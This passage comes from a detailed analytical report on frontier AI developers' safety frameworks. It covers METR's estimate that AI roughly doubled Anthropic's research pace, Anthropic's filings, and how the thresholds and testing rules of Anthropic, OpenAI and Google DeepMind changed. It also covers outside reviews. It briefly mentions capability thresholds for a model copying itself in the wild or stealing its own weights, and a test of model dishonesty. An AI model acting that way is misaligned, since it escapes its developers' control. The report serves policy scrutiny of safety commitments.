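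| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence interval includes both sides of a doubling. It is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only errors in the models' scores. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, for example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had given about 1.7, and that recent models used only inside the company raised the estimate to about 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

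Drawing on benchmarks and other evidence, most but not all of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. They did not think faster growth in training compute explained the increase, but one researcher they interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

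### What Anthropic withheld

Some of METR's reasons are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and indicate where a redaction mattered.

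The missing material includes forecasts of how future models would score and, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop progress from speeding up further. This matters directly for the threshold, which since July has required that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring greater acceleration. Outsiders can compare METR's benchmark estimate with public scores, but they have to take its conclusion about bottlenecks largely on trust.

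Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to the study in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

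Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But METR did not endorse that reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report.

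### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic reported its determination in a registration statement, which companies must file to sell shares to the American public and which describes their business and risks for investors. Anthropic revised its account of the threshold twice in about two weeks.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
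| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | *Amendment No. 2* (2026) | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Zinner, who compared the three filings, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

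The admission of 2 November may refer to the acceleration that METR measured. METR dates the change to around October 2025, but in February 2026 Anthropic still thought that progress had been relatively steady. The filing, as Zinner quotes it, does not identify the episode, but Anthropic explains in it that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A benchmark can show faster progress only after a company has done the research that produced the better model.

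The system card and the final filing are compatible, despite appearing contradictory, because Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so the company had not met the threshold in the first way. The second depends on how fast models improve, and Anthropic based its determination on that pace and on its expectations of future models.

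The acceleration test is an unusual capability threshold because it concerns the pace of progress across a company's series of models, while a system card covers one model. Two companies could have identical models, and only the one that had recently been improving its models at double speed would meet the test. It is not obvious what it means for a single model like Mythos 5.2 to meet the test or fall short.

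In the last filing, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Judging by the system card from the day before, that sentence may still have been true, but it would have confused almost everyone next to a determination that the company had met the threshold.

### Productivity ran far ahead of progress

The choice of measure mattered a great deal in 2026. Estimates of how much more Anthropic's staff could do rose much faster than estimates of the speedup in its models' improvement.

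| Period | Work done by staff | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2 times, the median in the staff survey | "Relatively steady" |
| April | 4 times, a figure people discussed after Mythos Preview | Above trend, which Anthropic credited to human research |
| April to mid-July | 8 times as much code per engineer | Less than 2 times; 1.97 by METR's calculation |
| October | 12 times, the average in informal staff polls | About 2 times, in METR's judgement |

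The figures in the middle column are rough and don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In the October polls, staff used Slack emoji to vote on how much faster they did their own work, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

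Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict meaning of a fourfold gain, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical employees worked without AI but did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely. If people mean only that they write code four times as fast, the claim is much easier to believe and implies much less about the pace of research.

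If Anthropic had kept the productivity reading, it could have declared the threshold met in spring on almost any of these figures. The reading it chose, progress in "aggregate capabilities", is closer to what people fear, but it is also hard to measure. METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across benchmark tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results are easier to grade. If models improved twice as fast at those tasks but only slightly faster at open-ended research, the threshold's wording does not make clear whether progress in aggregate capabilities had doubled in pace.

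It may also matter whether the threshold refers to Anthropic's own progress or the whole industry's. METR's estimate falls from 1.9, which is nearly a doubling, to 1.4, which is well short of one, when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Neither explanation settles which pace the policy refers to.

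### Which months belong in the baseline?

METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold requires twice the fastest extended pace the company has seen without significant AI contributions, so a slow stretch in METR's period could make the acceleration look larger than it would against the policy's baseline. METR said Anthropic may have had such a stretch before late 2025. If the fastest qualifying pace was 20% above METR's average, a measured speed of 1.9 times that average would be about 1.6 times the policy's baseline.

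It is especially unclear whether the last months of 2025 belong in the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused that year's speed-up, and METR agreed that such factors probably played a large role. If AI's contribution was not yet "significant" and the fast period lasted for three model generations, those months could count toward the baseline, and reaching the threshold would mean doubling an already high pace. If AI's contribution was significant, they would be excluded and the required pace would be lower.

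So deciding that AI helped a lot in late 2025 makes the threshold easier to cross, because it keeps the baseline low and makes it more plausible that automation caused the acceleration.

### Is 80% enough?

Before Anthropic's determination became public, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She based her own reading on Anthropic's policy and the acceleration study, which she described as the work of colleagues.

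METR's central estimates seem to fall short of Anthropic's threshold. Progress had roughly doubled, and AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which is a substantial part. But the threshold also requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That expected pace includes the other 20% of the increase, so doubling the earlier pace is not enough.

If the past pace is 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2, because hiring and other factors account for the remaining 0.2. The current pace is then only about 1.7 times the pace without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). With the same 80% share, the current pace would have to reach about 2.7 to be double the pace without AI. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high, but its central estimate was much lower.

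Cotra's conclusion holds if "without significant AI contributions" means that the older trend continues. The pace without AI is then 1, so a current pace of 2 is a doubling. The conclusion is harder to defend if the comparison includes the people Anthropic has hired since. This second reading better fits the August claim, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

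Nobody can measure the 80% share directly, either. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. If the share were 50%, the pace without AI would be 1.5, and AI would be making progress only a third faster.

### Observing a doubling, or expecting one

The word "expect" let Anthropic make its determination without resolving most of these questions about the past. Allowing this makes sense because waiting for benchmarks would delay the decision until much of the acceleration had already happened.

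However, "expect" also makes it hard to say when Anthropic met the threshold. In July, one indicator stood at 1.97 by METR's calculation, and Anthropic believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. A rise of less than 2% would have brought that indicator to a doubling, and it would have been natural to expect this within a few months. One could therefore argue that Anthropic met the threshold in July without having observed a doubling. The best reply is that the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that a doubling relative to the past is not enough without the other conditions.

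In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is similarly puzzling, because a company that expects to observe a doubling soon has already met the part of the test that requires expecting one. The wording makes sense only if "may" expresses less confidence than "expect". The filings, as Zinner reports them, don't explain what raised Anthropic's confidence over the following eight days.

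Well-informed people also have very different expectations about AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If Anthropic had asked forecasters like these at the start of 2026, it would probably have concluded that a doubling was not imminent.

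As Zinner points out, the filing gives no details of the forecast behind the determination. It does not identify the future models or give a size or date for the acceleration. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not share them because of the company's redactions. Without a published forecast, outsiders will have little to compare with the results when those models arrive.

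## What operational detail did later versions add or drop?

Anthropic mostly made the wording of its AI research threshold more specific as it revised it, but its rules for testing models became less specific over the same years. The first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave some details of how the companies would look for dangerous abilities, such as sample tests, testing schedules and safety margins. All three companies have since dropped many of these details.

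### The rules Anthropic dropped in 2024

Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to specify its tests in advance and get its board to approve them. Testers were supposed to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities, for example by training it further on relevant tasks. They had to repeat the tests every three months, or sooner if effective compute had quadrupled, and leave enough of a buffer that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale.

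Under the fourfold and sixfold rules, if a model passed with a full buffer and Anthropic then quadrupled its effective compute before the next test, a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4) would remain. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, a sixfold buffer covered roughly six months of progress.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic removed the 1% rule and the buffer, and stopped specifying tests in advance. It instead required an affirmative case (an argument backed by evidence) that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. Testers had to match the effort the company expected from attackers and give informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

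The affirmative case is stricter in one way, because it has to cover whatever the company knows about the model, whereas a model could pass a fixed list of tests because the list left something out. But "sufficiently far" has no number, and the new elicitation rule is harder to check. An auditor could have confirmed that testers had used 1% of the compute. To confirm that they had matched the attackers' efforts, the auditor would first have to decide whether the attacker is a graduate with a few hundred dollars or a team with millions.

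Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. The argument is persuasive, because a sixfold increase in scale might barely affect one ability and transform another. It is weaker for the 1% rule, which only required Anthropic to spend a certain amount. Anthropic said it dropped that rule because specific methods can become outdated.

Version 2.0 also weakened the threshold that Anthropic had defined most precisely. In 2023, a model crossed the autonomous replication threshold if it succeeded at 50% of the listed tasks, and crossing it automatically called for stronger safeguards. From October 2024, autonomy was only a checkpoint, which required more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but not the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it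 studied the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. That may well be right, but the change removed the automatic requirement for stronger safeguards from a threshold with a pass mark and left it in place for the vaguer weapons threshold.

Five months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months after version 2.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old promise, it would probably have had to define tests for ASL-4 before that release.

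### Were the placeholder tasks part of the policy?

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed how well it had followed the first version. It found four shortcomings, and version 2.0 loosened or removed several of the rules involved.

| Expectation under the 2023 policy | What Anthropic did | Approach from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished three days late | Test every six months |
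| Use the autonomy tasks in the policy | Used different tasks | No tests specified in advance |
| Establish a sixfold buffer | Did not design the tests in one domain to do this | Informal estimates |
| Draw out the model's full abilities | Left out basic techniques in some tests, such as taking the best of several attempts | Match attackers' expected efforts and keep track of gaps |

The autonomy tasks in the policy were "placeholder" tasks, and Anthropic replaced them with ones that it considered a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous about whether this was enough. The policy could be read as letting staff replace the placeholders whenever they had something better, or as requiring Anthropic to amend the policy first because the tasks were part of it.

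Anthropic would have run the same tests under either reading, but the second protects outsiders more, because they would have known which tasks counted before seeing the results if Anthropic had amended the policy first. The new tasks may well have been better, and Anthropic disclosed the change itself, but it did not report in the review whether it chose them before seeing how the model performed.

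Anthropic resolved the ambiguity about whether changing a test required amending the policy by removing specific tests from the policy. From the review, it concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better compliance tracking. It could also have concluded that the exact rules were working, since they made lapses such as a three-day delay easier to identify than a standard like "sufficiently far" from a threshold would have.

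### From lists of safeguards to arguments

The first two generations of Anthropic's policy paired thresholds with safety levels, each with a list of required controls. According to GovAI, the old policy covered two levels beyond current abilities, although Anthropic never clearly defined the higher standards. Anthropic stopped defining future levels this way in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, because it found specific lists "overly rigid" for abilities that do not exist yet.

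Anthropic applies the same reasoning to tests, writing that it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

The move to arguments gives the undefined degree terms more influence. For known weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic training. The developer should then argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If a company counts only a large increase as significant, its models will cross the threshold later, and it can more easily argue that its safeguards are good enough. Under the old policy, it would still have had to meet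 a standard that didn't depend on the same word.

In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports. These give readers much more detail about actual models than the 2023 policy did, but only after the company has run its tests. Some thresholds also became more detailed during 2026, through the footnotes on novel weapons and the worked example of doubled AI progress. However, GovAI noted that Anthropic removed the thresholds for radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

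### OpenAI's four levels become two

In its 2023 beta framework, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped the lower levels because it had not used them operationally. This is largely true, since the beta let OpenAI release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, which is the same as requiring a rating below High.

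But the description of Medium also helped readers interpret High. In cybersecurity, a model was Medium if it increased attackers' productivity past some efficiency threshold. OpenAI's example was more than doubling the speed of key tasks, so readers could infer that a doubling was not enough for High. Version 2 has no such guide to how much a model must do to remove "existing bottlenecks". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the loss of the lower levels for a similar reason, since he had used them to compare models that were all well short of dangerous.

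Some abilities also moved to a different level, or dropped out altogether.

| What the model enables | 2023 beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert creates a known biological threat | Medium | No level |
| An expert develops a weak new biological threat | High | No level |
| Someone with basic relevant training creates a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone at all creates a known threat | Critical | High |
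| An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |

Mowshowitz thought the new biological thresholds were stronger and made more sense. They are clearer about the baseline, which the beta described only as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, but they cover less. In 2023, OpenAI treated a weak new threat as High because it could be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences are much weaker. Under version 2, a model could enable a weak new threat without crossing any threshold.

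The cyber thresholds show that exact wording can be less useful than vague wording. One of the beta's two conditions for Critical required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". That condition is exact, but perhaps no model will ever meet it. Version 2 replaces this wording with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is vaguer but much easier to satisfy. Astra, which failed most of the challenges in Irregular's tests, could hardly have met the old condition. Mowshowitz described the cyber thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged, which seems to understate the difference.

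### The tests with blanks in them

The beta also included a sample scorecard that described possible tests. In one, biologists with PhDs would write instructions for developing a moderately dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT. Another would use undergraduates who had taken some biology courses. Most of the scores were placeholders such as "X%", and OpenAI labelled the whole scorecard illustrative, so it hadn't promised to run these tests. Readers could still see who might take part, what they would do and what the baseline would be.

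In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes two types of testing, automated evaluations and "deep dives" such as laboratory studies, but does not include the indicative thresholds for the automated evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the document contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to turn to the system cards.

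OpenAI also changed when and how it tests models. In the beta, it planned to test them throughout training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and to use versions fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested. Version 2 ties most testing to planned releases. It calls for a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for relying less on compute, since its newer reasoning methods could unlock abilities without as much training. But it did not list the removal of the doubling rule in its change log, which Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on because it was incomplete.

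### Persuasion and autonomy

Under the beta, a model was High in persuasion if its content could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in version 2. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

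OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the dangers of persuasion need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

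OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz concluded that it must be the last one, and objected that people might be unable to undo the harm because a model had persuaded them not to. His objection is good for a model at the old Critical level, but much weaker for one that writes effective campaign leaflets. Removing persuasion did eliminate some of OpenAI's vaguest wording, since nobody has measured how persuasive a country-wide change agent is. A related category, "harmful manipulation", has since appeared among the risk tiers in OpenAI's separate governance framework, from May 2026.

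In the beta, a model could reach Critical in the autonomy category by surviving and copying itself "in the wild", by stealing its own weights, or by doing AI research without human help. When OpenAI divided the category, only the research route kept a Critical level, as part of self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes that the cyber thresholds still cover a model stealing its own weights.

OpenAI also dropped a useful example. In 2023, it illustrated autonomous research with a model that finds and validates a way to double compute efficiency. An observer could check this by training two comparable models, one with half the compute of the other. Version 2's "superhuman research-scientist agent" is much harder to test. Mowshowitz considers all three of the old routes well below that level, so OpenAI's Critical threshold for research became harder to reach as well as harder to test. Version 2's alternative,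 the fivefold speed-up, is only a lagging indicator.

OpenAI expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still working on the revision when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026. According to Constantin, it plans to involve outside organisations in the revision. Meanwhile, its guidelines on safety cases for training have moved in the same direction as Anthropic's policy.

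### Google DeepMind's schedule and its missing number

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it promised regular testing but dropped those figures.

The first framework also gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of how a model might significantly accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 gives no figure for this acceleration.

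Google DeepMind now explains that its baseline for weapons excludes generative AI. The first version compared the model's help with unspecified "other means". Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind stopped treating autonomous replication as a separate threshold. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category. Version 3.1 added the lower Tracked Capability Levels and the glossary.

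### More exact about abilities, less exact about tests

| Versions | Main additions | Main removals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Affirmative case; AI research threshold | Tests specified in advance; sixfold buffer; 1% rule; replication as a threshold |
| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.2 | Separate AI research levels; threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
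| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.4 | Risk reports; footnotes on novel weapons; worked example of doubled progress | Lists of safeguards for future levels; lower AI research threshold; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | Baselines of 2021 and 2024; "thousands" of deaths; criteria for tracking a risk | Low and Medium; persuasion; sample tests; testing when compute doubles |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 to 3.1 | Baseline without generative AI; manipulation threshold; lower levels; glossary | Testing schedule; threefold speed-up; autonomy threshold |

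The frameworks became more exact only in some parts. Later versions mostly added detail about what a dangerous model could do, and compared with what. The detail they dropped was mostly about how and when the company would look for such a model, though some of it, such as Google DeepMind's threefold speed-up, was part of a threshold. The wording for how much a model must help in biology hardly changed. OpenAI required "meaningfully improved assistance" in 2023 and "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in 2025, and Anthropic still uses "significantly help" for known weapons.

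Developers have a strong case against writing fixed tests into a policy. Anthropic argued in 2024 that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Later results supported this argument. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so tests from 2023 would have revealed almost nothing about the model if the policy had still relied on them.

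Firm commitments also create the pressure that Karnofsky described. GovAI notes that a company facing costly safeguards or a pause has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold. It is easier for a company to be candid when less depends on the answer. An exact test leaves less room to avoid the declaration, but it also gives the company a reason to change the test.

Unless a company names its tests in advance, it can decide what a threshold means after seeing the results. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one test misses it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A company that could choose afterwards which test mattered most would therefore have a 67% chance of finding a reassuring result, without falsifying anything. Weighing all the evidence together reduces this danger only if the company doesn't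 adjust the weights to get the answer it prefers.

A company can change its tests often and still announce each change before running them, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI shouldn't lock in its tests, but he wanted it to explain which ones it currently used, why it had chosen them and what they might miss. OpenAI already sets its indicative scores in advance, so publishing them would take little extra work. If publishing them would help attackers or let developers train models to the test, the company could instead give the scores to an outside reviewer before testing begins, and the reviewer could later confirm that they hadn't changed.

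## What have reviewers criticised, and how do developers reply?

Most of the criticism so far has concerned a single company. Two organisations have graded many companies on the same questions, and both concluded that the thresholds are too vague. The clarity of the thresholds is a small part of what they graded, so their overall scores are weaker evidence about wording than they look.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

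*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 means the framework never mentions the matter and 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps.

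The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A composite framework that earned the best mark any company received on each criterion would score 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis instead of the 39% the composite would earn.) A company with the median score could therefore triple it by matching the best existing framework on each criterion.

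Copying would help much less with thresholds. Two criteria cover how well a company defines them, one in words and one in numbers.

| Company | Overall | Thresholds defined in words | Thresholds defined in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% |
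| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI already have the highest marks in both columns, so neither could improve them by matching a competitor.

These two criteria make up only about 4.4% of the overall score (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.90, using the paper's weights). If Anthropic had defined every threshold perfectly, in words and in numbers, its score would have risen from 34% to about 37%. A low overall score mostly reflects other criteria, such as those on audits, risk officers and security.

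Even the marks for thresholds depend partly on how many levels a framework sets, as well as on its wording. Google DeepMind earned 25% for its qualitative threshold definitions partly because it mostly had one level for each risk, while OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Google DeepMind has since added a lower level, which would probably raise its mark even though "severe" is still undefined.

The scores in the column for numbers are harder to interpret. Amazon earned 25% for "material uplift", although it gives no figure, because a trial can measure uplift. OpenAI also earned 25%, although it specifies a fivefold speed-up in AI research. Meta earned 0%, yet the paper lists thresholds that are "more clearly quantitatively defined" among Meta's strengths.

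These marks are all for the 2025 frameworks. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. Its earlier ratings are only roughly comparable. According to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), Meta's score rose from 14% to 22% in a year, but the first round also covered documents other than the frameworks.

### A panel instead of a checklist

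For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first overall with a C+. For safety frameworks alone, it received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, each received an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none either, but each received a D−, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams.

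The panel found that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", which leaves the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. The panel also criticised companies for weakening their promises to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this criticism.

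A panel can notice what a checklist misses, such as a company whose conduct doesn't match its document. But nobody can trace a grade of C+ to a particular phrase. One reviewer criticised Meta for leaving its thresholds "undisclosed", although Meta publishes them. The reviewer may have meant the details of the scenarios behind the thresholds, which Meta withholds.

The two reviews' agreement that thresholds are vague is not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index. The reviews rank the companies differently, with Stelling and colleagues placing Meta just above Google DeepMind.

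Neither review reports how often its raters agreed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two colleagues then checked the results, so no two people scored the same criteria independently.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators of how well they had kept promises to the US government. The scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), and the ambiguous wording of the promises was a main source of disagreement. The result suggests that careful readers can differ on about a quarter of such judgements, although these promises were not capability thresholds.

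Five of the nine companies in the index answered the institute's questionnaire, but they did so before the grading, so their answers are not replies to their grades. The companies defend inexact wording mostly in their own policies and announcements.

### Precise thresholds in the wrong place

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining its thresholds while setting them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. They assessed whether a commitment existed but had no way to check whether it was good.

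xAI's framework from August 2025 shows how this could happen. The Future of Life Institute recorded two numerical thresholds in it while gathering evidence for its previous index. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results could check both. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the honesty threshold. The threshold for biology and chemistry measures how often a model refuses, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Even without any tricks, a person who asked 50 restricted questions of a model that answers 4% of them would get about two answers.

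The institute noted that xAI had not tied either number to a threat scenario. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI only 10% for numerical thresholds, so precision alone was not enough for a high score here. They also wrote that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate, though xAI's limit on answers looks very much like one. They may have discounted it because xAI had not linked it to any level of capability.

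The reviewers' marks for testing frequency are a clearer case of rewarding precision over strictness. Anthropic received 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Naver received 90%, although its interval was three months and Anthropic's was six.

### Can an outsider show that a company broke its word?

The main objection to undefined terms is that they make it hard to show whether a company kept its promise to act if a model reached a threshold. To prove a breach, an outsider has to establish that the model reached the threshold and that the company did not act. If the threshold depends on an undefined word, the company can usually choose a reading under which the model fell short. That reading may seem strained, but nothing in the text excludes it, so the outsider can't prove the breach. For the same reason, a company that behaved well can't prove that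 it kept its promise.

Stelling and colleagues similarly found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

xAI has provided an example of each situation. It had committed to sharing its test results, then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Everyone could see that the card was missing. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks, and Grok 4's results exceeded them. The draft was not yet in force, so this was not a breach, but outsiders could make the comparison. The final framework, published the next month, omitted those thresholds, and with them the means of making the same comparison for the next model.

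The argument doesn't apply to a model that is over the threshold on every plausible reading. It is also stronger as a claim about proving a decision wrong than about predicting one. OpenAI has treated successive models as High in biology, so anyone could have guessed the later decisions from the earlier ones without knowing what "meaningful" means. But if OpenAI stopped doing so for a model near the threshold, nobody could use the framework's text to show that the decision was wrong.

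Even without exact public wording, an independent auditor could hold a company to account by seeing its internal criteria and checking whether it had applied them. Stelling and colleagues accept this in principle and gave credit for outside audits under some criteria. However, Anthropic committed in 2025 to reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor doing such a review could confirm that the right people had signed a determination, but not that it rested on a sensible interpretation of "significantly help".

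### Is it too early to measure?

Anthropic and Meta have both argued that the science of evaluation is too immature for exact thresholds. SaferAI's scores partly support this argument. A composite of best practices would score 75% in governance, where companies can borrow methods from banks and power stations, but only 39% in risk analysis, which includes thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt existing governance methods, whereas methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

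The argument is especially strong against SaferAI's own recommendation, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, that companies set a numerical limit on risk and turn it into signals they can act on. One such limit, from the glossary by Stelling and colleagues, is a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage in a year.

If 100 groups a year attempted an attack on that scale with a model's help, each group's chance of success would have to be below about 0.01% to keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 1%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trial attempts, even if none succeeded. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. A company would have to estimate the risk from a long chain of assumptions, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

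But immature measurement doesn't explain why a company would remove a definition it already had. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind described a model that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, released seven months later, dropped the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one without any. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's marks for these changes and found no clear justification for them. Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to remove the figure, such as deciding that a doubling was the wrong level, but that wouldn't explain removing the dates, which required no measurement.

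As with those dates, developers could define many of these terms without better tests of AI models, for example by stating how many deaths are "severe" or what counts as "moderate" skill.

### Training to the test, and helping attackers
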